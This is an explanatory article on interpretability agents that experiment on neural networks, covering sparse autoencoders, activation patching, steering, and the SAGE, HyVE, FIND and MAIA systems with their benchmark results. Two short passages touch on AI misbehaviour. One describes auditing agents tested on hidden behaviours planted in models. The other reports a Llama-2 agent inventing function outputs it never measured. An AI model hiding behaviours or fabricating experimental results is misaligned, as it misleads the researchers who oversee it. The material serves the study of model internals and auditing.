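# Interpretability agents that design and run their own experiments

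## What interpretability agents are and the experiments they can run

An interpretability agent is an AI system that investigates another neural network by running experiments on it. It looks at one part of the network, proposes what that part does, tests the proposal, and revises it if the results contradict it. Nearly all such agents run on a large language model or on a vision-language model, which also accepts images. They are used in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a network does from its internal workings.

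Interpretability research exists because nobody specifies what each weight in a neural network is for. Engineers choose an architecture and a training procedure, and the procedure adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the network performs well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what anyone understands about how they do it.

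For years researchers worked on that gap by hand. They would form a hypothesis about one component, choose an input or an intervention to test it, look at the result and start again. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) note in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* that explaining a single mechanism this way has typically taken several people and a good deal of time. An interpretability agent takes over this cycle, including the choice of the next experiment. The network under study is called the subject model, and the model that does the agent's reasoning is called the backbone. The two often differ greatly in size. For example, Haklay and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.1, a commercial model from Anthropic, to study GPT-2 Small, among others.

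### The parts of a network that agents explain

The simplest part is the neuron, a unit that outputs one number, its activation, for each input. In a language model, it outputs one number per token, which is a word or part of a word. Some neurons have clear meanings. Barez and colleagues cite studies from 2015 and 2016 that found neurons tracking quotation marks, line length and brackets. Many others are polysemantic, meaning that they activate for several unrelated things, so no short description fits them. A popular explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts have to share neurons. Barez and colleagues treat this as an unproven hypothesis and cite work in which polysemantic neurons appeared even when there were enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

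Whatever the cause, the trouble with neurons pushed researchers toward features. A feature, in the most common usage, is a direction in the space of a layer's activations: the further the activation vector points that way, the more strongly the feature is active. The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on the subject model's activations. It turns an activation vector *x* into a much longer vector *f*, most of whose entries are zero, and then rebuilds *x* from *f*:

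$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The *W* terms are learned matrices, the *b* terms are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f\|_1$$

where the first term penalises a bad reconstruction, the second penalises activity in *f*, and λ sets the balance between them. Each entry of *f* is one SAE feature, active on few inputs and, with luck, tied to a single concept. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, give the example of an autoencoder with 16,000 of them. Training attaches no names to the features, so somebody or something has to work out afterwards what each one stands for.

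Today's language models are almost all transformers, and transformers have larger parts with a rough division of labour. An attention head carries information from one position in the text to another. An MLP layer (for multi-layer perceptron) transforms the information at each position separately. Both add their output to a running vector, the residual stream, which passes from the first layer to the last:

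$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell$$

Because the heads' contributions are added together, an experimenter can delete or replace one head's contribution and run the rest of the model as usual. Many interpretability experiments depend on this.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components that together carry out a task. The standard small example is continuing a repeated sequence, such as predicting C after A B C A B. One attention head copies a trace of each token onto the position after it, so the position of C also carries a trace of B. When the model reaches the second B, another head, called an induction head, attends to the position with a trace of B and makes C, the token there, the likely next token. Barez and colleagues report that these two kinds of head suffice for the behaviour in a two-layer attention-only model, but that the picture is more complicated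 in larger models. Researchers have good automatic methods for finding which components belong to a circuit, but explaining what each one does is still mostly manual. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) therefore tries using agents to explain them.

Some agents, called auditing agents, search a whole model for hidden or unwanted behaviours. Nobody knows all the hidden behaviours of an ordinary model, so researchers often test these agents on a planted behaviour, which they have trained or prompted into the model so that the audit has a known answer.

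### Explaining a component in one pass

A simpler and cheaper alternative to agents is a method that OpenAI researchers published in 2023, which Atkinson and Feucht describe in their class notes *Automated Interpretability* (2024). The researchers ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 50,000 text examples and kept the 20 on which a given neuron's activation was highest. They showed GPT-4 these examples with the activations, and it wrote a short explanation of what the neuron fires on. GPT-4 then acted as a simulator, using the explanation to predict the neuron's activations on test text. The score was the correlation between predicted and true activations. Scores were mostly low, fell further for neurons in deeper layers, and dropped steeply as the subject model grew.

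The approach spread anyway. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) mentions its use on the SAE features of Claude 3 Sonnet, and describes the general practice as collecting contexts that activate a feature and having a larger model look for the pattern. The explanation is one-shot, meaning the backbone writes it in a single pass from evidence that somebody chose in advance. When a trusted reference explanation exists, researchers can skip the simulation and ask another language model, called a judge, whether the new explanation matches it.

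Neurons tend to activate rarely, so a random sample of text produces mostly zeros, and the OpenAI team found that the explainer did better with top-activating examples. But those examples show what a component responds to most, not where the response stops. Suppose all twenty examples contain the word "can't". They fit the labels "the word can't", "negative contractions", "contractions", and "statements about what somebody is unable to do" equally well. Twenty more examples of the same kind would not rule out any of these labels. Testing one sentence with "won't" would rule out at least one, whether or not the component responded to it.

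Scoring can expose an over-broad label. If the test text includes near misses, the simulator predicts activation where there is none and the correlation drops. But a low score doesn't show what is wrong with the label, and a one-shot method has no step for finding out. Barez and colleagues describe a version that re-investigates features with low scores, which brings it closer to an agent.

### The loop, worked through one feature

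Han and colleagues report such a case, involving feature 24625 from layer 23 of Qwen3-4b, a small open-weight language model. The feature comes from a transcoder, a close relative of the sparse autoencoder (SAE) that learns to imitate what an MLP layer computes. Neuronpedia, a public site that hosts machine-written labels for such features, listed it as English negative contractions using "n't". SAGE, the agent-style system that Han and colleagues built for SAE features, tested the same feature over several rounds.

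SAGE begins its loop by using Neuronpedia to collect the ten text segments that activate the feature most strongly, so at this point it has the same kind of evidence as a one-shot method.

Then it proposes competing hypotheses. SAGE starts with four, and Han and colleagues instruct the model to include at least one negative control, a claim about what should not activate the feature. Haklay and colleagues' agent proposes three to five in every round. Proposing several matters because, with only one hypothesis, almost any sentence that activates the feature looks like confirmation.

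Each hypothesis yields a prediction. A sentence with "won't" should strongly activate a feature that covers negative contractions in general, but should not activate one that covers only "can't". Khan and colleagues make this step explicit in their system, HyVE, where the agent writes a plan before it runs anything. The plan states the prediction under test and the results that would support or refute it. This seems worthwhile because a language model that sees the result first can usually come up with an explanation that fits it.

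SAGE passes the test sentence through the subject model and records the feature's activation. The activation was zero in the second test, on "won't", and in the tenth, on "don't". Comparing these results with the predictions ruled out the general label. SAGE then revised its description, and finally described the feature as a detector for the "'t" after "can" that still works when the spelling, punctuation or line breaks change.

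One feature is weak evidence that the loop works. Han and colleagues chose it for a table of illustrations, and the final label is still hedged, with references to moderate activations and "occasional spillover". But the case clearly shows the kind of error that one-shot labels are prone to, and how little it takes to correct it.

Systems differ in how they revise hypotheses and when they stop. SAGE sorts each test into one of four outcomes. It accepts a hypothesis when strong activations match the prediction, rejects it when repeated tests fail, and refines the wording after a partial match. When a result contradicts the prediction, it keeps the hypothesis for the moment and writes a different test to find out why (Han and colleagues call this "refute"). SAGE stops when it has accepted or rejected every hypothesis or has used up its turns, and a final review can ask for more tests at most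 three times. HyVE makes a yes-or-no decision after each validation. If the hypothesis is supported, it moves on to the next component. If the hypothesis is refuted, it adds it to the context for the next round so that the agent can see what it has already ruled out.

Haklay and colleagues' agent chooses when to stop, and does so by submitting a final hypothesis instead of requesting another experiment. It averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component. Letting the agent choose saves effort on easy components. But if it stops after one supporting result, it submits a guess in the same format as a well-tested finding.

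### Experiments on inputs

All the tests on feature 24625 varied the input and measured the activation. Experiments of this type show what triggers a component.

Dataset search is the most basic of these experiments. The experimenter runs a large collection of texts or images through the subject model and retrieves the ones with the highest activations. This has the advantage of using natural inputs, and it can find triggers that nobody would have thought of. But it can't find anything the dataset lacks, and it finds only associations. If the sentences containing "can't" also happen to be informal, the search alone can't show whether the word or the informality causes the activations.

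An agent can avoid both limits by writing new inputs. It can compose sentences that distinguish between two hypotheses, including near misses that are rare in any corpus. But the quality of the test then depends on which inputs the agent thinks to write, and a component's behavior on contrived inputs may have little to do with its behavior on ordinary ones.

Editing an input is the most controlled option, because it changes one thing and holds the rest constant. Editing text can be as simple as swapping a word, but editing images takes a generative model. Atkinson and Feucht list two such models among the tools available to MAIA, an agent for vision models: Stable Diffusion, which makes an image from a written description, and Instruct-Pix2Pix, which alters an existing image on instruction. With these tools, an agent can take a photograph that activates a neuron, remove a single object and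 measure the activation again. If the edit also changes the lighting or background, the comparison no longer isolates the effect of the object.

An agent can also study a model's behaviour without using activations. Barez and colleagues describe agents that write prompts, sample the subject model's answers, look for a pattern and choose the next prompt accordingly. Tools that use only inputs and outputs are called black-box tools, while those that read or change the model's internals are called white-box tools. An agent with only black-box tools cannot explain a mechanism, but Barez and colleagues still consider its explanations valuable if they let people predict the model's behaviour on new inputs.

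### Reading and changing the internals

Some white-box tools only read a model's internals, while others intervene on them. Khan and colleagues build this distinction into HyVE, which has one library of helper functions for observing and another for validating.

An agent can read a model's attention patterns. For a chosen position in the text, the pattern gives the weight that an attention head puts on each position it can draw from, and the weights add up to one. A head that puts most of its weight on the previous token probably carries information from there. The pattern does not show what that information is or whether the model uses it, and Barez and colleagues note the long debate over how far attention can serve as an explanation. Heads often put a large share of their weight on the first token for no obvious purpose, so Haklay and colleagues drop that token and rescale the remaining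 weights before giving them to the agent.

The logit lens is a reading of the residual stream. A language model turns its last hidden vector into scores for every word in its vocabulary by multiplying it with a matrix, the unembedding matrix *W_U*. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the vector *h* at an earlier layer:

$$\mathrm{logits}_\ell = W_U h_\ell$$

Haklay and colleagues also apply the model's final normalisation step first. The output is roughly what the model would predict if it stopped computing at that layer. Early layers tend to give diffuse guesses and later ones narrow toward the final answer, so an agent can find the layer where the right word begins to rise in the predictions. This is a good way to get a hypothesis, but it doesn't show which component raised the word, and it can miss information that a layer holds in a form the last layer doesn't use.

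To find out what a component causes, an experimenter has to change it. The crudest method is ablation, which means setting the component's output to zero or to its average value and measuring the change in the model's performance. A large drop means the component is necessary for the task. A small drop is harder to interpret because models often have redundant pathways, so another component may do the same work after the first is ablated.

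Activation patching asks a narrower question. Take the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a capable model completes with "Mary". Now change the giver, so that Mary gives the drink and the right answer is "John". The experimenter runs the changed prompt, saves the output of one attention head, and inserts it into the run on the original prompt, leaving everything else to proceed as normal. If the model now leans toward "John", that head carries information about who is giving. Barez and colleagues define the effect of patching a set of components *S* on an input *x* as

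$$s_S(x) = M(f(x)) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde{h}_S]})\big)$$

where *M* is some measure of the model's answer, such as the difference in score between "Mary" and "John", and the term on the right is the same measure with the foreign activations in place. An effect near zero means that the component does not carry this particular difference. It may still matter for something that both prompts have in common, so the choice of the second prompt decides what the experiment can find. An agent that writes its own prompt pairs can get this wrong without any error message.

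Patching can also test whether a proposed circuit is sufficient for a task. The experimenter keeps the circuit intact, replaces the activations everywhere else, and checks whether the model still does the task. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the behaviour.

Steering, the opposite of ablation, means increasing an SAE feature or adding a vector to the residual stream, then reading what the model writes. One common way to build the vector uses pairs of texts that differ in the trait of interest, such as an assistant keeping to its advice under pressure and an assistant giving in. The experimenter records the activations for both texts in each pair, averages the differences, and adds the result to the activations while the model generates text. Steering feature 24625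 could show how it affects the words that come next, which test sentences with "won't" and "don't" cannot reveal. Successful steering shows that the direction can influence the behaviour, but not whether the model has other representations of the same thing. Barez and colleagues also cite findings that a steering vector built from one set of examples often works less well on related tasks.

The gap between triggers and effects also affects how to grade an explanation. Atkinson and Feucht relay a criticism by Huang and colleagues (2023) that an explanation should hold up under intervention as well as predict a component's activations. The OpenAI team tested this by replacing a neuron's true activations with those the simulator predicted from the explanation, then measuring how much the subject model's output changed. The test took a lot of compute, so they used the correlation for most of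 their results.

### How much the agent decides

Researchers use the word "agent" for a wide range of systems. Barez and colleagues call the model that reads activating texts and writes a label in the classical pipeline an "Investigator Agent", although it chooses no experiments. It is more useful to distinguish these systems by which decisions the researchers have left to the language model.

In a fixed pipeline, researchers set the experiments in advance and the language model only writes up the results. Haklay and colleagues built one to compare with their agent. They picked ten prompts, ran every tool on them, chose the patching prompts at random from the task's dataset, and gave all the results to Claude Opus 4.1 to explain in a single pass.

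A scripted loop leaves more of the work to the model. In SAGE, calls to GPT-5 serve as explainer, test designer, analyser and reviewer, and they supply the hypotheses, test sentences and verdicts. The order of steps is fixed. The type of experiment is fixed too, since SAGE can write a text and measure an activation but cannot switch to an ablation. The tests still depend on earlier results, which is enough to refine a hypothesis from "n't" to "can't".

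A full agent also chooses the experiment. The one that Haklay and colleagues built can use the logit lens, activation patching, attention patterns and a helper that numbers the tokens in a prompt, in any order and on any prompts. HyVE is harder to classify. Its sequence of observing, hypothesising and validating is as fixed as SAGE's, but the backbone writes and runs its own Python code while observing and validating, so it can build experiments that no helper function covers. In InterpAgent, the system in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), a coordinating agent chooses whether to call a subagent that extracts SAE features or one that explains them, and each subagent then follows its own pipeline.

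An agent with more freedom can follow up a puzzling result with an experiment that no designer of a fixed pipeline could have listed in advance. It can also fail in more ways. It may call a tool with the wrong arguments, or write code that crashes or measures something other than what it intended. When HyVE's code crashes, Khan and colleagues give it the error message and let it try up to five times, but code that runs and measures the wrong thing produces no error message.

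## Early tests on functions whose behaviour is known

Checking an agent's explanation requires a correct answer to compare it with, and nobody has one for a neuron in a real network. Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) therefore wrote their own functions for *FIND* (Function Interpretation and Description). They built more than 2,000 small functions that imitate things found in neural networks, and asked language models to work out what each one does without seeing its code. The paper also introduced an agent for this task, which they call an automated interpretability agent.

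### The functions

FIND has 1,000 numeric functions, 1,000 string functions and 275 "synthetic neural modules".

The numeric functions take a number and return a number. Most are textbook shapes, such as a straight line, a sine wave or an absolute value, with randomly chosen parameters, and 15 per cent are the sum or product of two simpler functions. Schwettmann and colleagues then added complications that real networks might present. About 15 per cent of the functions have random noise in their output. About 15 per cent have a corrupted part of the domain, where the function returns values close to its average. When the corrupted interval has two ends, it is only 5 to 20 units wide, and the agent has to search for it between -128 and 128. In another variant, also about 15 per cent, a small neural network approximates the formula.

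The string functions edit text. Of these, 300 perform one operation, such as reversing a word, and 700 combine operations. For example, replacing the last letter of "apple" with the next letter of the alphabet and then reversing the result gives "flppa".

The synthetic neural modules most closely resemble parts of a language model. Each one uses Vicuna-13B, an open-weight language model, which follows a hidden instruction. There are 200 entity functions, which respond to words related to a concept. Most cover one concept, but 60 cover two unrelated ones to imitate polysemantic neurons. The other 75 are relation functions, which map a word to a fact about it, such as a country to its capital. There are 25 plain relations and two corrupted versions of each, which return "undefined" for some inputs, such as all South American countries.

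An entity function asks Vicuna to answer 1 if the input word is related to the concept and 0 if it is not. Its output is a number between 0 and 1:

$$s = \frac{p_1}{p_0 + p_1}$$

where *p₁* and *p₀* are the probabilities that Vicuna assigns to answering 1 and 0. The output therefore varies continuously, a little like a neuron's activation.

### How the agent investigates a function

Schwettmann and colleagues' 2023 agent was an off-the-shelf language model with a prompt and one command, which ran the function on whatever inputs the model chose. The prompt encouraged the model to run many tests, and the agent stopped when it wrote its final description. For numeric and string functions, it also had to write Python code that reproduced the function's behaviour.

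In one of their examples, GPT-4 investigated an entity function for road transport. It first tried "cat", "dog", "fish", "tree", "car" and "house". The function returned 0.98 for "car" and almost zero for the rest. A second batch, mostly words for emotions, included "bicycle" (0.41) and "airplane" (0.001). GPT-4 guessed that the function responded to transport and tried more vehicles, getting 0.98 for "bus", 0.13 for "train" and 0.0004 for "boat". In the last round it tried "motorcycle" (0.95) and "scooter" (0.54), as well as a helicopter, a submarine and a spaceship, which all scored about 0.001. It concluded that the function was selective for ground transportation vehicles. This is nearly right, but trains are ground transportation too, and the low score for "train" suggested that the concept was narrower.

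The second example is numeric, and the agent made a worse mistake on it. The hidden function was

$$f(x) = -4.5\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{2\pi}{5.9}(x - 5.7)\right) + 5.2$$

which is flat at 9.7, falls steeply around *x* = 5.7, and is then flat at 0.7. GPT-4 tried a few widely spaced points, saw that the output changed somewhere between -50 and 50, and tested every whole number in that range. This was a sensible plan, and the results had the fall in plain view: 8.05 at 5, 3.81 at 6 and 1.23 at 7. GPT-4 then wrote that the function falls between -6 and 0. It had run the right experiment and misread the results.

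### Scoring the answers

To score code for a numeric function *f*, Schwettmann and colleagues ran the agent's version *g* over the range from -128 to 128 and computed a normalised error:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[(f(x) - g(x))^2]}{\mathbb{E}[f(x)^2]}$$

They counted any error below 0.1 as a success, which is fairly lenient. By a rough calculation from the two formulas, GPT-4's misplaced step has an error of about 0.04 and would pass, because the function is flat over most of the range and the agent got the flat parts right. For string functions, they compared outputs on ten test strings and accepted only exact matches.

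Descriptions in words are harder to score. When asked whether a description agreed with the true one, GPT-4 treated "road transportation" and "transportation" as the same answer, so Schwettmann and colleagues used what they call a unit test instead. A judge model reads the agent's description and three examples of behaviour, one from the function being described and two from other functions, and picks the example that fits. It does this ten times per function, and random guessing would score about 0.33.

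The judge was a version of Vicuna fine-tuned for the task. Given the true descriptions, it picked the right example at least 95 per cent of the time for every type of function. This figure may overstate its accuracy, because the judge was trained on descriptions of the same functions. As a better check, human workers did the same test on some of GPT-4's descriptions, and their scores for individual functions correlated with the judge's at about 0.9.

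### Results by function type and backbone

The table gives the scores of agents that started with no example inputs, with the average number of times they queried the function.

| Backbone | Numeric, code | Strings, code | Strings, description | Entities, description | Relations, description | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13b | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 1.4 |
| Llama-2-70b | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 1.4 |
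| GPT-3.5 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 2.1 |
| GPT-4 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 4.1 |

GPT-4 did best on every type of function. The two Llama-2 models mostly scored at chance and often never ran the function. On an entity function for journalism, the smaller one made up scores of 0.8 for "dog" and 0.4 for "tree", then described the function as giving higher scores to physical objects.

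Schwettmann and colleagues put the GPT-4 agent's overall failure rate at 48 per cent, but its scores varied widely with the measure used. On string functions, it scored 0.82 for its descriptions and 0.23 for its code. Code has to get every detail right, while a vague description can still be good enough to pick one example out of three.

### Typical errors

The GPT-4 agent often missed local exceptions. It usually described a corrupted relation in almost the same words as the uncorrupted one, although the prompt stated that part of the domain might behave differently. The scores barely reflect this, because only two of the ten unit-test items for a corrupted relation came from the corrupted part. The agent even scored slightly higher on corrupted relations than on plain ones. The 0.78 for relations therefore measures how well the agent found the general rule, and is little evidence of whether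 it would notice an exception.

The agents probably missed details because they explored too little. In Gordon (2024), *AI agents help explain other AI systems*, MIT's news article on the work, Rott Shaham attributes this to insufficient sampling in noisy or irregular regions. The agents also tended to start with simple words such as "apple", "dog" and "car". These are a reasonable way to find a function for road transport, but they don't help find one that responds to *The New York Times* or to arachnids.

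### Starting from examples

For each entity and relation function, Schwettmann and colleagues therefore gave the agent ten inputs to start from, two related to the function and eight distractors. They also tested a one-shot method, in which the same backbone model was shown the function's outputs on those ten inputs and described the function. They call this method MILAN, after an earlier system that labels neurons from precomputed examples.

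| Function type and backbone | Agent, no examples | One-shot, ten examples | Agent, same ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entities, GPT-3.5 | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Entities, GPT-4 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Relations, GPT-3.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Relations, GPT-4 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.92 |

In three of the four rows, the one-shot method scored well above the agent that started without examples. For that agent, the scores don't support the claim in their introduction, which Gordon repeats, that the agent outperforms non-interactive methods. The last two columns give a fairer comparison because both methods had the same examples. There, the agent's extra experiments added 0.18 for GPT-4 on relations and nothing on entities, with smaller gains for GPT-3.5.

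However, the examples were unusually good because they came from lists written by people who knew the right answer. For a real neuron, the examples would have to come from a dataset search, which might not return any as clear.

### Later tests with newer models

There appear to be no published FIND scores for newer backbone models, and the group's page at MIT CSAIL, where most of the team worked, lists no later version of the benchmark. The scores above are three years old and a poor guide to how current models would perform. The closest newer evidence comes from studies outside interpretability that also ask language models to work out hidden functions.

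In *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o on hidden list-processing programs, formal languages (rules for which strings of symbols are allowed) and an equation from economics. GPT-4o stopped improving after about ten randomly chosen observations, while a Bayesian algorithm designed for each task kept improving. GPT-4o did better on all three tasks when it could choose its own queries.

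To find out why, they gave GPT-4o the data from an earlier run in which GPT-4o had chosen the queries, but did not let it make any of its own. It did worse than when it ran the experiments. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from testing its own current guess, not just from having better data. But in this condition GPT-4o also had to do without the written analysis that went with each round of queries, so some of the gap may come from having less room to reason.

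Other models have had trouble exploring too. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction*, tested 19 models on 96 hidden systems, including circuits, ciphers and mechanical systems. With ten turns to explore, OpenAI's o3 did best on five of the six task types. It averaged over 70 per cent on most of the easy systems and about 40 per cent on most of the hard ones. Yin and colleagues found that all the models were poor at using earlier answers to plan their next queries, a problem similar to the one in FIND.

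It is also unclear how much choosing inputs carefully helps. *Explore, Then Commit* (2026) had models recover hidden scientific laws, and compared random inputs with two methods that score candidate inputs first. GPT-4.1-mini with a code interpreter recovered 9 of 24 laws from random inputs and 10 with either scoring method. GPT-4.1 recovered 11 from random inputs and 10 with either method. The scoring methods gave closer numerical predictions, but a difference of one law in 24 is too small to show that they help models find the right law.

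### The case for and against built functions

The main argument for testing agents on built functions is that it makes errors visible. Researchers can tell that an agent missed a corrupted interval because they put it there. Real components rarely allow this since, as Haklay and colleagues point out, their explanations often have no clear ground truth. Published analyses can stand in for it, but the agent's underlying model may have been trained on them. Haklay and colleagues found signs that Claude Opus 4.1 had memorised at least one of the tasks they used. FIND has a milder form of this problem because its functions and answers have been public since 2023, though anyone rerunning it could generate new numeric and string functions with the same code.

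The main objection to FIND is that all its functions follow rules that its makers could write down, while a real neuron may follow no such rule. The entity functions also take single words or short phrases, whereas a language model's neurons respond to tokens in running text. The task is easier, too, because the agent is told in the prompt that an entity function measures association with one or more concepts, which is not guaranteed for a real component.

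The known answer is sometimes only approximate. Schwettmann and colleagues checked each entity function on ten related words and ten unrelated ones. Outputs averaged 0.85 on the related words and 0.08 on the unrelated ones. But the function for hiking averaged only 0.38 on related words, and the one for linguistics averaged 0.46 on unrelated words. An agent that described these functions accurately could receive a lower score for doing so.

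FIND also covers only black-box experiments, while most interpretability work depends on looking inside the model. Gordon describes the benchmark as a setting that "translates to real-world performance". Schwettmann and colleagues more cautiously call it a test of "necessary, but not sufficient" capabilities, and FIND doesn't test whether an agent that does well on it would do well on a trained network. A failure is easier to interpret, because an agent that can't find a simple concept behind a clean output will probably struggle with a noisy neuron.

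Later test sets still have known answers but more closely resemble real networks. MAIA's developers built synthetic vision neurons, and Khan and colleagues built AgenticInterpBench, a benchmark of circuits whose workings are known by construction.

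## MAIA: an agent that experiments on neurons in vision models

MAIA (Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent) applies the approach of the 2023 FIND agent to image models. In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) tested it on trained networks and synthetic neurons, then used it to improve an image classifier. The FIND agent could only run a function on an input, while MAIA can also search a dataset, create and edit images, and request a separate description of what the images show.

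### The backbone and its tools

MAIA's backbone is GPT-4V, a vision-language model that OpenAI released in 2023. A system prompt gives it the documentation for a small Python library, and a user prompt sets the task, such as describing one neuron. In each round, GPT-4V writes a Python function, and an interpreter runs it and returns the results as numbers and pictures. GPT-4V then writes another function or gives its answer.

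The library has two classes. `System` represents the neuron. MAIA specifies a model, a layer and a unit number, and can then pass any list of images to that neuron. For each image, it gets back the neuron's highest activation and a copy of the image with everything darkened except the region that activated the neuron most. A neuron often responds to only one part of a picture. If a photograph of a man in a suit activates it, the copy shows whether the activation was strongest at his face or his tie.

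`Tools` contains the functions for running experiments:

- `dataset_exemplars` runs the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, through the subject model and returns the 15 images with the highest activations.
- `text2image` makes new images from captions that MAIA writes, using Stable Diffusion v1.5.
- `edit_images` makes an image from a caption, has Instruct-Pix2Pix alter it on instruction, and returns both versions.
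- `describe_images` and `summarize_images` send images to a fresh instance of GPT-4V, which knows nothing of the earlier experiments or the current hypotheses.
- `log_experiment` saves results for later rounds.

The fresh instance hasn't seen the hypothesis, which is meant to limit confirmation bias. A model that has just proposed "neckties" is likely to see neckties in an ambiguous picture. However, MAIA chooses which results to log and loses the rest, so it can drop a result that would have counted against a later hypothesis.

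Under the user prompt, MAIA must list hypotheses after each experiment, some general and some very specific, and continue until it has proved or disproved all of them. It may update the list only when an image produces a higher activation than before. This rule probably keeps MAIA from pursuing weak responses, but it seems poor for testing hypotheses, because an input that fails to activate a component can be the most informative result, as "won't" was for feature 24625.

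### One neuron, from the first call to the label

MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models*, a news article about the project, describes how MAIA investigated one neuron. MAIA began with `dataset_exemplars`, as it often does. The images showed people in formal clothes, with close-ups of their chins and necks. From these, MAIA proposed that the neuron responded to facial expressions, chins or neckties.

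It then tested each idea separately by generating and editing images. A simplified program for the necktie hypothesis would look like this:

```python
def run_experiment(system, tools):
    captions = ["a portrait of a man in an open-necked shirt"]
    edits = ["replace the open collar with a bow tie"]
    images, titles = tools.edit_images(captions, edits)
    activations, highlighted = system.neuron(images)
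    notes = tools.describe_images(highlighted, titles)
    tools.log_experiment(activations, highlighted, titles, notes)
```

The program makes a portrait and a copy with a bow tie, measures the neuron's activation on both, gets an independent description of the highlighted regions, and saves everything. MIT CSAIL reports that adding a bow tie to a picture of a face increased the neuron's activation. If the edit changed nothing else, the person's chin and expression can't explain the increase.

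That result supports a label about neckwear but leaves open how broad the label should be. The neuron might respond to bow ties only, to all ties, or to anything at the collar. It might also respond only when a person is in the picture. In an example from Rott Shaham and colleagues, MAIA tested this kind of question by generating images of a bow tie on a pet and on a child.

At the end of an investigation, MAIA writes a longer description and a short label. Its prompt requires the label to be specific ("dogs running on the grass", not just "dog") and to cover everything the neuron responds to. If the neuron responds to unrelated concepts, MAIA joins them with "OR".

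### Synthetic neurons with known labels

To check labels against a correct answer, Rott Shaham and colleagues extended the idea behind FIND to images and built 85 synthetic vision neurons that look the same to MAIA as real ones. Each detects a concept specified in words. Grounded DINO, a model that finds objects matching a written phrase, looks for the concept in an image, and SAM, a segmentation model, outlines it. The synthetic neuron returns the image with the concept outlined and uses Grounded DINO's confidence as its activation.

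Some of these neurons respond to a single concept, such as stripes. Others imitate polysemantic neurons by responding to either of two concepts, such as a dog or a car. There are also conditional neurons, including one that responds to a dog only when there is a leash in the picture. The concepts come from a dataset of 60,000 descriptions that people wrote for neurons in seven vision models.

The baseline was MILAN, a 2022 captioning model trained on human descriptions of neurons. It labels each neuron in one shot from its top-activating images, and Schwettmann and colleagues named their one-shot method in FIND after it. For a human comparison, eight interpretability researchers labelled a quarter of the neurons using the same Python library as MAIA. They needed a median of seven interactions per neuron, and as many as 39 for difficult ones.

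Crowd workers then saw a neuron's true label and two descriptions, and chose the description that matched the label better. For a neuron whose true label was "tail", for instance, they chose between "fluffy and textured animal tails" and "circular objects and animals". The workers preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's in 73 per cent of trials and to the experts' in 53 per cent. They preferred the experts' descriptions to MILAN's in 83 per cent.

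MAIA's lead over MILAN is clear, but the 53 per cent is best read as a tie. A quarter of 85 neurons is about 21, and ten judges for each makes roughly 210 trials, so a result three points above an even split could easily be chance. Rott Shaham and colleagues give a margin of error of 0.1 points, which is far too narrow for so few trials. The test also only compares two descriptions, so the preferred one may still be wrong.

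The synthetic neurons are simpler than many real ones because they can respond only to concepts a detector can find. Rott Shaham and colleagues note that their method can't imitate a neuron that responds to edges, or one that responds to the spoke-like pattern shared by flower petals and bicycle wheels.

### Predicting the activations of real neurons

A real neuron has no true label, so the next test measured how well a label predicts the neuron's behaviour. Rott Shaham and colleagues sampled 100 neurons each from ResNet-152, a convolutional network trained to classify images; DINO, a vision transformer trained without image labels; and the CLIP encoder, a ResNet-50 trained to match images with text.

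For each neuron, GPT-4 read the label from each method and wrote seven captions for images that should activate the neuron and seven for unrelated images. The three methods (MAIA, MILAN and the experts) together gave a pool of 42 captions. For each label, another instance of GPT-4 then picked the seven captions from the pool that fitted it best and the seven that fitted it least. DALL-E 3, an image generator from OpenAI, made the images, and the neuron's activation on them gave the score. If a label is good, the neuron should activate strongly on the images that fit it and weakly on the unrelated ones.

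Pooling the captions penalises incomplete labels. Suppose a neuron responds to trains and dogs, and one method labels it "trains". If the captions came only from that label, the label would score well. With the pool, GPT-4 may pick another method's dog caption as unrelated to "trains", and the neuron's high activation on the corresponding image lowers the label's score.

The table gives the average activation on the images that should activate the neuron, then on the unrelated ones. It includes CLIP-Dissect, another one-shot method, which uses CLIP to choose the best match from a list of concept words.

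| Source of the labels | ResNet-152 | DINO | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 2.99 / 1.42 | 1.03 / -0.32 | 2.79 / 1.74 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 3.37 / 1.14 | 0.44 / -0.20 | 3.36 / 1.55 |
| MAIA | 3.50 / 1.33 | 1.93 / 0.54 | 3.41 / 1.75 |
| Experts | 4.15 / 1.34 | 1.97 / -0.23 | 3.29 / 1.89 |

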